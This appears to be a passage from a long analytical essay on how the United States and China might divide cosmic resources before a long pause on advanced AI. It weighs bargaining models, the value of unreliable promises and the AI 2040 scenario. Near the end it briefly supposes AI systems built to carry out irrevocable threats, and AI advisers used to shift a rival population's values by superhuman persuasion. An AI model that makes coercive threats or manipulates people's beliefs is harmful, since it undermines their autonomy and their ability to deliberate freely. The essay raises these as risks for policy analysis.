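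Lermen's argument is about humans facing a superintelligence. Two great powers that both had advanced AI would be much closer in strength, so the argument would apply fully to them only if one gained a decisive strategic advantage. Human societies can be that unequal too, as the Aztecs and the Spanish were.

The most interesting reply is that the stronger side needs property too. One reader of the post brought up the hawk-dove game, a model from evolutionary biology in which animals either fight over a resource or give way. Animals that follow a convention such as "whoever arrived first keeps it" do better than those that always fight and those that always yield. Wolf packs, for instance, keep largely to their own territories. If a powerful AI ignored the convention whenever it met someone weak, it might weaken a rule it relied on with its equals.

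Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that violent expropriation is unattractive even when easy, because once it becomes normal, anyone could be the next victim. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi uses this point to argue that people should let AIs own property, because AIs that depended on the property system would then have a reason not to rob or kill humans.

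This protects a division only if a state that seizes another's share still has someone to fear. If thirty states of similar strength held shares and one seized another's, the rest would have good reason to unite against it, and it could not be sure of staying strong. With only two powers, the winner takes everything and no rival remains to do the same to it. Its own citizens might worry about the precedent, but governments have often seized enemy property in wartime while protecting property at home. Assadi's argument is therefore a reason to give shares to many parties, but it gives little reassurance about a division between the United States and China.

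### Promises that might not hold

A promise can be worth having even if the stronger side may break it. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), suggests that countries make some "dubiously enforceable promises" before advanced AI arrives. They could promise not to use it to violate one another's sovereignty, by force or by superhuman persuasion, and to give other countries a say in major decisions. They could also choose a default way to distribute future resources and promise to change it only with broad agreement. Finnveden would prefer enforceable promises, but he thinks that even a long list of promises to other nations, passed into law by the US Congress, would have some value if it made the US more likely to act on them.

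A law could have that effect because a state consists of many people. Officials and soldiers who opposed a breach could appeal to the law, and leaders would have to break their own country's law in public. But domestic politics can also make a breach more likely. Powell shows that a faction in power may start a war that is bad for the country as a whole if victory would help it stay in office.

A strong power could also meet the requirement of broad agreement by threatening the voters. But a default would at least determine what happens when talks fail. Without one, the strongest party could treat every share as open to negotiation.

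An agreed default might also serve as a focal point. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, many picked Grand Central Station. Finnveden reasons similarly about threats. Many situations could settle into any of several stable outcomes, depending on what people expect of each other, so a proposal made well in advance may change what it is rational to do.

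In the illustration where war destroys two fifths of the prize, the rising power would expect to get 48% of the original prize from a war and the declining power 12%. Any division that gives the rising power between 48% and 88% is better for both than fighting. A treaty naming an equal split could lead everyone to expect 50%, when the rising power might otherwise have held out for 88%.

It could also help with the problem of empty space. Suppose the rising power settles slightly more than its half. If the declining power believes that one concession will lead to another until it has only 12% left, it has little to lose by fighting immediately. The rising power would get 48% from that war, so it does better to stop at the agreed line. Fearon describes Finnish leaders reasoning this way in 1939, when they refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland because they expected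 him to use the advantage to demand more. The threat to fight over a small loss does not always work. It failed in that case, and the Winter War followed.

If war would destroy only a fifth of the prize, the rising power would expect to get 64% of it by fighting, so it wouldn't accept an equal split even if that split were a focal point. An earlier agreement can help the two sides choose among divisions that the stronger side already prefers to war, but it can't make the stronger side accept any others.

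An agreement that people consider unjust would also make a poor focal point. The forum post *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI determines permanent rights over cosmic resources, and argues that people should refuse to accept it as a default. A government that wanted to reopen such a division would easily find supporters.

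### What an unreliable deal is worth

The 10,000-unit example, in which each power values the contest at 100 guaranteed units, gives a rough idea of what a promise like Finnveden's is worth. Suppose the powers agree on an equal split and the eventual winner has a 30% chance of keeping its word. If signing costs nothing, the value of the deal to each power is

0.3 × log₁₀(5,000) + 0.7 × 2 ≈ 2.51

which corresponds to about 323 units. A promise that the winner will probably break still makes each side's position more than three times as good.

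But a power that trusts the deal might cut its forces, open its laboratories to inspectors, or stop work on a weapon that its rival is developing in secret. If this lowers its chance of winning after a breach from 50% to 10%, the contest that follows a breach is worth 0.4 to it instead of 2. The value of the deal then falls to about 1.39, or 25 units, a quarter of what having no agreement would be worth.

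| Chance that the deal holds | Value if signing costs nothing | Value if relying on it cuts the chance of winning after a breach to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 5 |
| 30% | 323 | 25 |
| 50% | 707 | 112 |
| 70% | 1,546 | 512 |
| 90% | 3,381 | 2,339 |

A power that exposed itself this much would benefit from signing only if the deal had at least about a 49% chance of holding. If that chance were 30%, signing would be worthwhile only if the power's odds after a breach stayed at about 32% or higher.

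The two powers can't both lose in this way, because one side's chance of winning rises as the other's falls. If both cut their forces equally, the odds stay even and the deal is still worth 323 units to each. The danger is that only one disarms. The other would then have a 90% chance of winning after a breach. The same unreliable deal would be worth about 4,260 units to it, so a power that never meant to keep its promise would be especially eager to sign.

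Finnveden's promises largely avoid this trap, because a country can declare a default distribution without giving up any weapons. The powers could sign early and keep preparing for a breach, but they would have to pay for those preparations throughout the pause. That kind of expense made Eisenhower consider starting a war.

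## The case for leaving most resources undivided

Dividing space early might be a mistake even if both powers were sure to keep to the division. Some writers would leave most of space unowned until the pause ends, or for much longer, because dividing it earlier means making decisions that the pause ought to inform. By Ord's figures, a pause of 10,000 years would put two millionths of the galaxies now within reach out of reach, so that loss is no reason to hurry. The powers feel pressure to divide early because they fear each other.

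### Deciding in advance what the pause is for

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests delaying settling space and lists questions about it that he cannot answer. They include whether everyone should get an equal share and, if so, whether "everyone" includes future generations, past generations and digital people. Some people may not care about owning a distant star. Some star systems might be better left as nature reserves, and people might prefer to govern other systems collectively.

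A treaty that gave half of everything to the United States and half to China would settle most of this in advance. It would exclude every other state from ownership and create no reserves unless an owner wanted them. Limiting the treaty to ownership, as Moorhouse suggests, would postpone only the question of how each owner uses its share. If people concluded after centuries of argument that nobody should own galaxies, the two owners could ignore that conclusion or demand payment for accepting it.

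MacAskill would rather make major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. But a great power might use the years before a renegotiation over who owns the Sun's energy to overpower the others, which no member of Intelsat could have done during its interim period.

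Leaving resources undivided also takes an agreement. Without one, MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", in which whichever country or company grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. An agreement made in haste could also divide resources by accident. The forum post *Carving up the future* points out that people can already draft principles for running the future, and that negotiators short of time might copy the wording directly. A proposal for equal shares written as a thought experiment could end up in a treaty because it was the only text available.

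### Signing away something nobody understands

Moorhouse's essay for Forethought also describes how early deals could go wrong. The main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might later realise that a bet was foolish even given what they knew at the time, which is a more serious problem than regretting a bet simply because they lost. For example, a person might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many uses for a galaxy. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, they may have no way to earn the claim back.

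In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money. A few insiders became extremely rich.

Two great powers would be better placed than a Russian pensioner with a voucher. They would have expert advisers, and an equal split would protect them even if neither knew what the resources were worth, because each would still get half. They could misjudge an unequal split much more badly. A government that saw no practical value in distant galaxies might accept the 2,150 units that the Nash solution leaves to the weaker side at odds of 80:20, and its successors would have no way to make up the difference. The comparison with vouchers would be closer if each power then gave its citizens tradable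 claims to parts of its half.

### Who is missing from the talks

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. They could reproduce much faster than humans, use less energy, live in places that would kill a person, and travel between stars far more easily. If two present-day states had already divided everything, these minds would come into existence on property that others owned, and might be owned themselves. MacAskill doubts that they would object, because he expects AI companies to train them not to.

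Waiting would give some of the absent parties time to arrive, but nobody knows what share they should have. Forethought describes a range of options. At one extreme, humans would keep all the power and own digital beings as they now own software. At the other, digital beings would have the same rights as humans, including the vote, and would soon be numerous enough to hold almost all the votes. Anyone who fears the second outcome has a selfish reason to divide space early, while humans are the only voters. Such a division would be unfair to digital minds, largely because they would have no say in it.

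Leaving resources undivided helps those who would be absent from an early division only if they have some power when the later one happens. A digital population still owned by its makers, for example, would gain nothing from the delay.

### Goods that no single owner would pay for

Private shares could also waste resources by the owners' own standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that nobody values enough to pay for alone. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies.

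Without an agreement, each of the million owners will use their one galaxy to make copies of themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it. They value that as much as a thousand galaxies of copies, so everyone is a thousand times better off. But each owner would do better still by making copies while the other 999,999 keep the agreement.

Whether owners gain from cooperating depends partly on how many there are. If *N* equal owners each value a unit of the shared good at a fraction *v* of a unit of their private good, they gain from cooperating when *N* × *v* is greater than 1. With a million owners, any *v* above one millionth is enough. If the only owners were two governments, each would have to value the shared good more than half as much as its own projects.

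In a second example from the same essay, 10 billion people have $100 trillion to spend. They care about necessities up to a point, about copies of themselves, and very slightly about the shared good.

| Who decides | Necessities | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost all of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
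| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

These figures support spreading resources widely and taxing the owners. They give little support to leaving resources undivided, since a single ruler who seized them all would spend nothing on the shared good. Dividing them between two powers would be nearly as bad, unless each power gave its half to its citizens and then taxed them.

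The best time to agree on such a tax is probably before anyone owns the resources, because afterwards every owner would benefit from an exemption. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people fund shared goods by voluntary contract, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. For example, an owner might modify their own mind to stop valuing the shared good, and so have no reason to pay for it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes sending an AI enforcer with every ship that leaves the Solar System, suggests that compulsory taxes might be the best way to fund galaxy-scale projects such as defence against aliens.

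The result depends on what people want. Much present behaviour fits a model in which people spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good, whatever it costs. If they kept doing so, coordination would make the shared good cheaper, but people would not spend more on it. The consensus might also be worthless or cruel. An early treaty could therefore fix the size of a common fund and leave the choice of what to spend it on to the deliberation.

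### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026, these arguments became attached to a concrete plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The forecasting group, which also produced *AI 2027*, offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China audit each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that the group moved its ideas about auctioning galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them too strange.

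The forum post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes those parts. People receive claims to space resources and can trade them for assets on Earth. Those who were rich before advanced AI buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by the standards of 2026. The supplement raises the possibility of a waiting period before anyone may sell, and of releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

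The critic thinks humanity would be lucky to get this future but does not accept its inequality. People soon tire of bigger mansions, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. The critic therefore describes the poor in this future as sentenced to die roughly a thousand times sooner because of how much money people had in one decade. If the critic is right, the argument for early deals is somewhat weaker, because Moorhouse's surplus disappears for anyone who values the last year of life as much as the first.

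The critic also worries about what people will do before the division. If they expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless risks to get rich first and resist safety measures that might delay a payout. By the critic's account, the supplement raises a similar concern, that people who expect bargaining power to determine the division will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the danger. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, but the critic expects people to game it.

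This is a good argument against any division that follows wealth or strength at the time of signing. It is much weaker against equal shares, because a bigger army or a richer economy won't increase a government's share if it will get half regardless. Leaving resources undivided wouldn't prevent a scramble either, since the resources would still be there and people would have longer to compete for them.

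The first of the critic's two remedies is to make shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs or sign away US Social Security benefits. The critic thinks the alternative has a worse record, and cites the Russian vouchers.

If one great power outgrew another during the pause, it could buy its rival's galaxies cheaply or threaten the rival into "selling" them. A ban on sales would also make such a breach harder to disguise. But it would stop an owner who had changed its mind from giving galaxies to digital minds, and it would rule out many of the moral trades that Moorhouse hopes for. Owners might also get around the ban. The critic suggests that anyone without a use for a star could mine it and send the output to Earth, and someone who sold that output in advance would have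 sold most of the star's value.

The second remedy is to allot only the resources within 1,000 light-years now, and to allot each further shell, another 1,000 light-years deep, through a later competition or civic process. If the parties made a mistake in one round, they could correct it in the next. The first shell contains millions of stars but only a tiny part of the Milky Way. The limit of what settlers can reach is 16.5 billion light-years away, so there would be about 16.5 million rounds. One round every thousand years would keep pace with settlers travelling close to the speed of light, though most of the rounds before they reached the Andromeda galaxy would have almost nothing to allot.

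The first round would matter more than its size suggests, because it includes the Solar System. A power that won most of the Sun's energy would enter every later round as the strongest bidder. If politics required it, the critic would accept a first round that reflected existing wealth, then adjust later rounds to keep them fair. But the winners of the first round would have the motive and the means to block the adjustment. One reader of the post argues more generally that people with more property use it to take property from those with less, often by paying for favourable laws. Another thinks people would win later rounds by cloning themselves. The critic suggests counting a person's clones as one entity, but after a few centuries of separate lives the clones would have good reason to object.

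In the discussion thread *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors gives a different answer to the problem of deciding too early. The author says the epilogue was meant to describe a possible outcome concretely, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems by the time it describes. The author accepts that it may be very hard to make those systems good enough at philosophy.

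### Safeguards for an early deal

In the essay for Forethought, Moorhouse prefers to allow some early deals with precautions, and to introduce the most promising kinds gradually. Many of the precautions apply to individuals. People might have to pass a test showing that they understood what they were giving up. A limit could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, so that they couldn't lose more than that by mistake. The rules could also forbid certain uses of the resources, such as building weapons.

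Other precautions would let people undo a deal. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, though poor judgement alone is seldom enough. Moorhouse would also consider letting a deal lapse if one side had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. The parties could agree in advance to let a particular future AI model decide whether this had happened.

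A clause that voids the deal if one side misjudged its terms could do more harm than good between great powers. At the end of the pause, the stronger side would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misjudged them, and the clause would give it an acceptable reason to abandon the deal. An AI judge could reject a false claim, but somebody would still have to enforce the ruling. A cap on the share of cosmic resources that can be divided before the pause is safer because it requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind. If the cap were 10%, the two powers could not make an irreversible mistake about the other 90%.

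Moorhouse also suggests giving a first deal an expiry date. The deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that time. But Moorhouse notes that if one side is stronger when the talks resume, the new terms will reflect that, and much of the benefit of the early deal will be lost. Both sides might also race to strengthen their positions before the expiry date, which could cause the original deal to unravel.

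### What each postponed tranche gives up

The 10,000-unit example can show how much is at stake. Suppose the two powers divide a fraction *f* of the resources equally before the pause and bargain over the rest at the end. If the later bargain gives each side a part of the remainder equal to its chance of winning a war on that day, *p*, then the first power's final share of the total is

*s*(*p*) = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*) × *p*

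When *f* is 1, *p* drops out and the shares don't depend on power at all. When *f* is 0.1, each percentage point that a side adds to its chance of winning adds 0.9 of a point to its final share.

| Allotted before the pause | Weaker side's total if the rest is split 90:10 | Weaker side's total if the stronger takes all the rest | Gain from raising one's odds from 80% to 90% before the later talks | Most that newcomers could get without anyone losing title |
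|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 500 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

As the last two columns show, any resources the powers leave open for digital minds or nature reserves are also open to whoever is strongest. The scramble the critic describes would continue after the first signing. Under the supplement's timetable, tranches would come due after a century and after a millennium, both within a pause of 10,000 years, and each would give the powers something to race for.

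Still, the powers can get much of the insurance by dividing a small part of the resources. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up stronger, the stronger takes everything left undivided, and both value resources by their logarithm. With nothing divided, each power's prospects are worth as much to it as 100 guaranteed units. Dividing 10% raises that to about 2,180, dividing half raises it to 4,330, and dividing everything raises it to 5,000. The last tenth accounts for only 25 units of the increase. Two powers that thought this way could therefore hold back a tenth of the universe for latecomers and lose almost nothing, even if they expected the winner to take it.

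These figures assume that the stronger side respects the first tranche. It would have less reason to seize its rival's share of a 10% tranche than its share after a full division, because it would gain only 500 units instead of 5,000. But by then it would hold 9,500 units, and its rival would be in a poor position to resist.

The powers could keep more of the decoupling by agreeing now on what happens if later talks fail. If the default for every postponed tranche were an equal split, neither side would have to accept worse terms because it had fallen behind. They could still make room for newcomers if both agreed. But either government could veto whatever the deliberation concluded, so much of the original objection to dividing early would apply again. The default would also need the same protection from the stronger side as any other title.

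AI 2040 assumes that this protection exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan is for the American and Chinese deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because arms control agreements tend to collapse. The supplement can still suggest allocating a tranche a thousand years from now because, in the scenario, trustworthy AI systems control the nuclear weapons by 2040 and would refuse to let anyone use them in a coup. States could safely leave most of space undivided if they could no longer fight over the later tranches, but if fighting were still possible, the weaker side would lose the later negotiations.

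## How much a stronger side would gain by breaking the division

In the 10,000-unit example, a power that keeps to an equal division has 5,000 units for certain. If it breaks the division and fights, it gets either 10,000 units or 1. How tempting this is depends largely on how much the power values a second 5,000 units when it already has the first. Moorhouse's case for signing early assumes it values them much less. The earlier illustrations of preventive war count every unit equally, and divisions look far more fragile in them.

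### The odds at which breach pays

With logarithmic value, fighting is worth 4*p* to a power whose chance of winning is *p*, and an agreed share of *r* units is worth log₁₀(*r*). The power gains by breaking the deal when

*p* > log₁₀(*r*) / 4

An equal share is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, so the power keeps to the deal until its chance of winning, *p*, passes 92.5%. If it valued every unit equally, it would expect about 10,000 × *p* units from fighting and would break the deal once *p* exceeded its share of the total, which is 50% in an equal division.

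The table shows how likely a power must be to win before it would break the deal, first if war destroys nothing and then if war destroys half the prize.

| Agreed share | Logarithmic value, nothing destroyed | Every unit equal, nothing destroyed | Logarithmic value, half destroyed | Every unit equal, half destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 54% | 2% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 81% | 20% |
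| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | Never | Never |
| 90% | 98.9% | 90% | Never | Never |

If war destroys half the prize, the winner gets 5,000 units, the same as its share under an equal division. However strong a side is, it would be risking that share for no gain. In general, a side cannot gain by attacking, whatever its odds of winning, if war would destroy at least as much of the prize as the treaty gives to the other side.

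Diminishing returns protect a division against moderate shifts in power. A power that valued resources logarithmically would keep an equal division even if its chance of winning rose from 50% to 80% during the pause and war destroyed nothing. One that valued every unit equally would break the division at 51%. But a power that was certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting would break any division, whichever way it valued resources, because 10,000 units are better than 9,999.

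The smaller a side's share, the lower the chance of winning at which it would break the division. Under logarithmic value, a power with 1% of the resources, or 100 units, would be willing to gamble them at even odds, because a contest at those odds is worth the same to it as 100 units. Suppose the leader at odds of 80:20 gets 7,850 units and its rival gets 2,150, as the Nash solution predicts. If the rival later becomes the stronger side, it will break the deal once its chance of winning passes 83%, whereas with an equal share it would have waited until 92.5%. A leader that isn't sure of staying ahead therefore has some reason to ask for less than it could get.

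Sides that value every unit equally have no margin for shifts in power under any division. If one side holds 70%, it will break the deal when its chance of winning rises above 70%, and its rival will break it when that chance falls below 70%.

The thresholds also depend on how much the loser keeps. By Ord's figures, the stars within reach put out about 3 × 10³³ times as much power as humanity uses today. If the loser kept only what humanity has now and the winner got all the rest, a side that values resources logarithmically would keep an equal share until its chance of winning passed 99%. If the loser could instead keep 1,000 of the 10,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the threshold would fall to 73%, because a side that expects its rival to be merciful risks less by attacking.

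### What a war would cost

A war fought on Earth could kill billions of people without harming a single galaxy, so it might destroy almost none of the prize. Its cost has to enter the calculation in some other way. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, values having nothing at 0 and having everything at 1, and subtracts the cost of fighting, *c*, on the same scale. A state prefers war to its present share when

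*p* − *c* > *U*

where *U* is what the share is worth to it. An equal share is worth about 0.925 if value is logarithmic and 0.5 if every unit counts equally. So even a power that was certain to win would hold back in the first case if the war cost it more than 0.075. In the second case, the cost would have to exceed 0.5.

One deterrent is the risk that a war ruins both sides and leaves each with no more than a defeated power would keep. If value is logarithmic in resources, a 7.5% risk of mutual ruin is enough to deter a power that would otherwise be sure of winning, but the risk has to reach 50% if every unit of resources counts equally. A few hidden nuclear submarines could plausibly create the smaller risk, while the larger one would probably require something close to a doomsday machine. A government that counted every unit equally would also care very little about losing its own cities,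 because everything on Earth is a tiny fraction of what it could win.

### Whether half the galaxies would be enough

Most people seem to want far less than all the galaxies could provide. An equal division would give the United States about 30 galaxies for each of its present citizens and China about 7, and it is hard to see what most of them would do with twice as many. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect most actors to have rapidly diminishing returns to wealth, and think the same is plausible for power. For example, they suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how rivals could share very large gains, also treats a logarithmic scale as often better for large quantities.

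In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill points out that rebellions are much less common in rich liberal democracies than they were among peasants and slaves. He thinks a big part of the reason is that people with comfortable, stable lives have a lot to lose and little to gain. This is suggestive, but elections and effective police could also explain why rich democracies have fewer rebellions. And a general who plans a coup stands to gain far more than an average citizen who rebels.

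Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such contentment would last. People satisfy their most limited wants first, so as they get richer, a growing part of each extra dollar goes to whatever they want without limit. At cosmic scale, almost all of it would. These remaining wants could be entirely selfish, though optimists often assume they will be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies, have ever more shrines to themselves, or own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Two powers that each wanted to have more than the other could never both be satisfied, however much there was to divide.

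The same essay considers billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Great wealth has evidently not turned most of them into altruists or conquerors, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people have unlimited wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls linear preferences, which count every unit equally, "reasonably likely".

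A government could easily value resources in both ways. If it gave equal weight to the logarithmic and linear scales, with each running from 0 for losing to 1 for winning, an equal share would be worth about 0.71, and the government would break the deal once its chance of winning passed about 71%. Even a partial desire for ever more galaxies therefore removes much of the protection.

Longer life is the easiest unlimited want to sympathize with. The critic of *AI 2040*'s epilogue argues that lifespans grow in proportion to energy. If so, a country that took its rival's half of the resources could double its citizens' lifespans.

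But even if more resources would let people live longer, the value of a life may not grow in proportion to its length. A person who valued every year equally would give up a guaranteed thousand years of life for a 51% chance of two thousand and a 49% chance of dying today. Few people now would take that bet, and it isn't obvious why the prospect of a longer life would make them more willing. The argument is stronger when it concerns the number of people, because a state that wanted to fill its share with new citizens would always have a use for more galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that the resources within reach could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ digital minds.

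A government with moral aims often values every unit equally too, for example if it wants there to be as many good lives as possible. Its temptation to break the division then depends on what it thinks its rival would do with the other half. Suppose it expects its rival to do 90% as much good with each unit as it would do itself. It would value an equal division at 9,500 units, 5,000 for its own half and 4,500 for its rival's. Taking everything would add only 500, so a war that destroyed more than 5% of the resources would not be worth fighting even if victory were certain.

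If the stronger side thought its rival's projects were worthless, a war would have to destroy half the prize to deter it. If it thought they were evil, even that might not be enough. Suppose each unit the rival held did half as much harm as a unit of its own did good. The equal division would then be worth only 2,500 units to the stronger side, so a certain victory would be worth having unless the war destroyed more than three quarters of the prize. The "never" entries for equal shares in the table therefore assume that neither power cares what the other does with its galaxies.

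### What leaders may want after a long pause

Governments would sign the division while they were poor by cosmic standards, and decide whether to keep it when they, or their successors, were much richer. Forethought makes a similar point about bargaining. People who want limited amounts of some things and unlimited amounts of others are easy to satisfy until they have enough of the first. After that, they care mainly about the second, and the same offer no longer satisfies them. A leader might sign for an equal share because it guarantees the country's survival, but a successor who takes survival for granted could think only about the 10 billion galaxies in the other side's share.

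The pause could also push the two powers' values apart. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people agree about a lot today partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who start from the same place will still be close together after walking 10 metres in any direction, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People now agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, one group could pursue pure pleasure and another the satisfaction of complex preferences, and each might see little worth in the other's ideal society. Values could also diverge as people redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers trained in different ways.

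If that is right, each side could come to value its rival's galaxies less as the pause went on, and so be more tempted to seize them. The comparison with walkers assumes that the sides reflect separately, though. In a long reflection they would argue with one another throughout, which ought to keep their values closer together. In the World Values Survey, countries tend to shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise, which is some evidence for this. Forethought doubts that the trend would continue, because it may result from economic conditions that advanced AI would end, or from the advantages of fitting in with trading partners.

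Competition within each country would also shape what its leaders wanted. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present save more, so over a long enough pause they could come to own most of the wealth. They would not necessarily be kind, since someone with a cruel ideology can also plan for a billion years. Longer lives might have a similar effect. A politician who will retire in ten years has little reason to value a galaxy that takes 50 million years to reach, but Bostrom and colleagues expect that more people would care about very remote gains if they thought they might be alive to enjoy them.

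A country that was a democracy when it signed might not remain one. MacAskill tells Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because nobody around them can challenge them. He adds that the struggle to win such power favours people with frightening personalities. A ruler like that would probably try to take more than the country's half.

*Convergence and Compromise* includes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the population at large. If nearly all altruists have such preferences, then about one person in ten will have them. The other nine would have much to lose from a war and little to gain, so in a country where they had a say, they might well restrain the one who wanted it. But over a pause of 10,000 years, each power would have many chances to be governed by someone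 with linear preferences when its odds of winning were good. Relying on a division that holds only if everyone's wants are limited would therefore be imprudent.

### Getting more without a breach

A stronger power may not have to break the treaty to get a larger share. In Powell's model, if both sides know the odds and costs of war, they never fight. The weaker side offers just enough extra to make war not worthwhile for the stronger side. The stronger side can't get more by threatening war, because both sides know it would rather accept that offer than fight. On paper, the change would look like a voluntary amendment to the treaty.

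The next table gives the number of units the stronger side would end up with after such an amendment, starting from 5,000 each.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Logarithmic value, war destroys nothing | Every unit equal, war destroys nothing | Every unit equal, war destroys a fifth | Either valuation, war destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,000 |
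| 90% | 5,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 9,500 | 7,600 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 7,920 | 5,000 |

If every unit counts equally and war destroys nothing, the treaty has no effect, because each side's share ends up equal to its chance of winning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* similarly predicts that compromises in general will reflect each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. If value is logarithmic in resources, shifts in power don't change the division across most of the range of odds. Beyond that range the division fails quickly, with the stronger side's share rising from 5,000 units to 9,120 as its chance of winning goes from 92.5% to 99%.

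The peaceful amendment depends on each side knowing how much war would hurt the other. When Powell drops that assumption, the weaker side has to guess how much to concede. It often offers a little less than would guarantee peace and accepts some risk of war. The risk is zero while each side's share is close to what it could expect from fighting, and generally grows as the gap between them widens. Decoupling keeps shares fixed while power shifts, so it creates the kind of gap that leads to a risk of war in the model. Historical studies of whether equal or unequal power makes war more likely have produced contradictory results, as one might expect if the risk depended on the gap between power and shares.

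Even if enforcement made every share perfectly secure against force, a power could still take its rival's resources by extortion without crossing the agreed boundaries. Suppose one power cares deeply about suffering and the other does not. The second threatens to fill 500 of its own units with suffering unless the first hands over resources. If the first considers each of those units twenty times as bad as a unit of its own projects is good, it would rather give up all 5,000 of its units than let this happen.

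Even a side without a stronger army could make a threat like this work if it convinced the victim that it would carry the threat out, despite gaining nothing by doing so. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that groups might do this by making binding commitments or altering their own minds. In *Project Ideas*, Finnveden says that someone who knew how to make AI systems reliable could program one to carry out a threat and then give it control. Standard game theory advises committing to something crazy before one's opponent does, which Finnveden thinks is a poor way to settle the future. President Kennedy put the risk that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at "between 1 in 3 and even", although neither side then had machines that could make a threat irrevocable. A power that pulled ahead in AI during the pause might be the first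 to have such machines, so it could still gain from a shift in power even if the shares were secure.

The best defence against threats is probably a known policy of never giving in to them. Finnveden suggests a norm against doing anything specifically because someone else doesn't want it, and asks whether this would also condemn economic sanctions and criminal punishment. *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. It also expects people with good moral views to be less willing to make threats, and so to lose resources to those who will make them.

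A power could also change what its rival wants. During the pause, people would be deciding what the future should contain, and many would ask AI systems for help. MacAskill points out in the Wiblin interview that AI systems already discuss politics and ethical dilemmas with millions of people, and that a handful of people at a few companies decide how those systems behave. A power that supplied the AI systems its rival's citizens consulted could influence what those citizens did with their half of the galaxies without taking any of it.

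Beliefs adopted under pressure can become sincere. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, a defining practice of the faith. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought groups this with religious conversion by conquest, the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War, and the abolition of slavery in many countries because of British pressure. Few people would want to reverse abolition, so this kind of influence isn't always harmful, but what people came to believe still depended partly on who was strong.

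Finnveden's proposed promise not to use superhuman AI persuasion against other countries would help if anyone could distinguish persuasion from argument. A treaty can't simply forbid one side to change the other's mind, because the long reflection is meant to change minds. Secure shares offer some protection, because an owner who remained unconvinced could still use its share as it liked. A stronger power would therefore have to persuade that owner. If a common vote decided how to use every galaxy instead, a majority could ban things that a minority valued highly.

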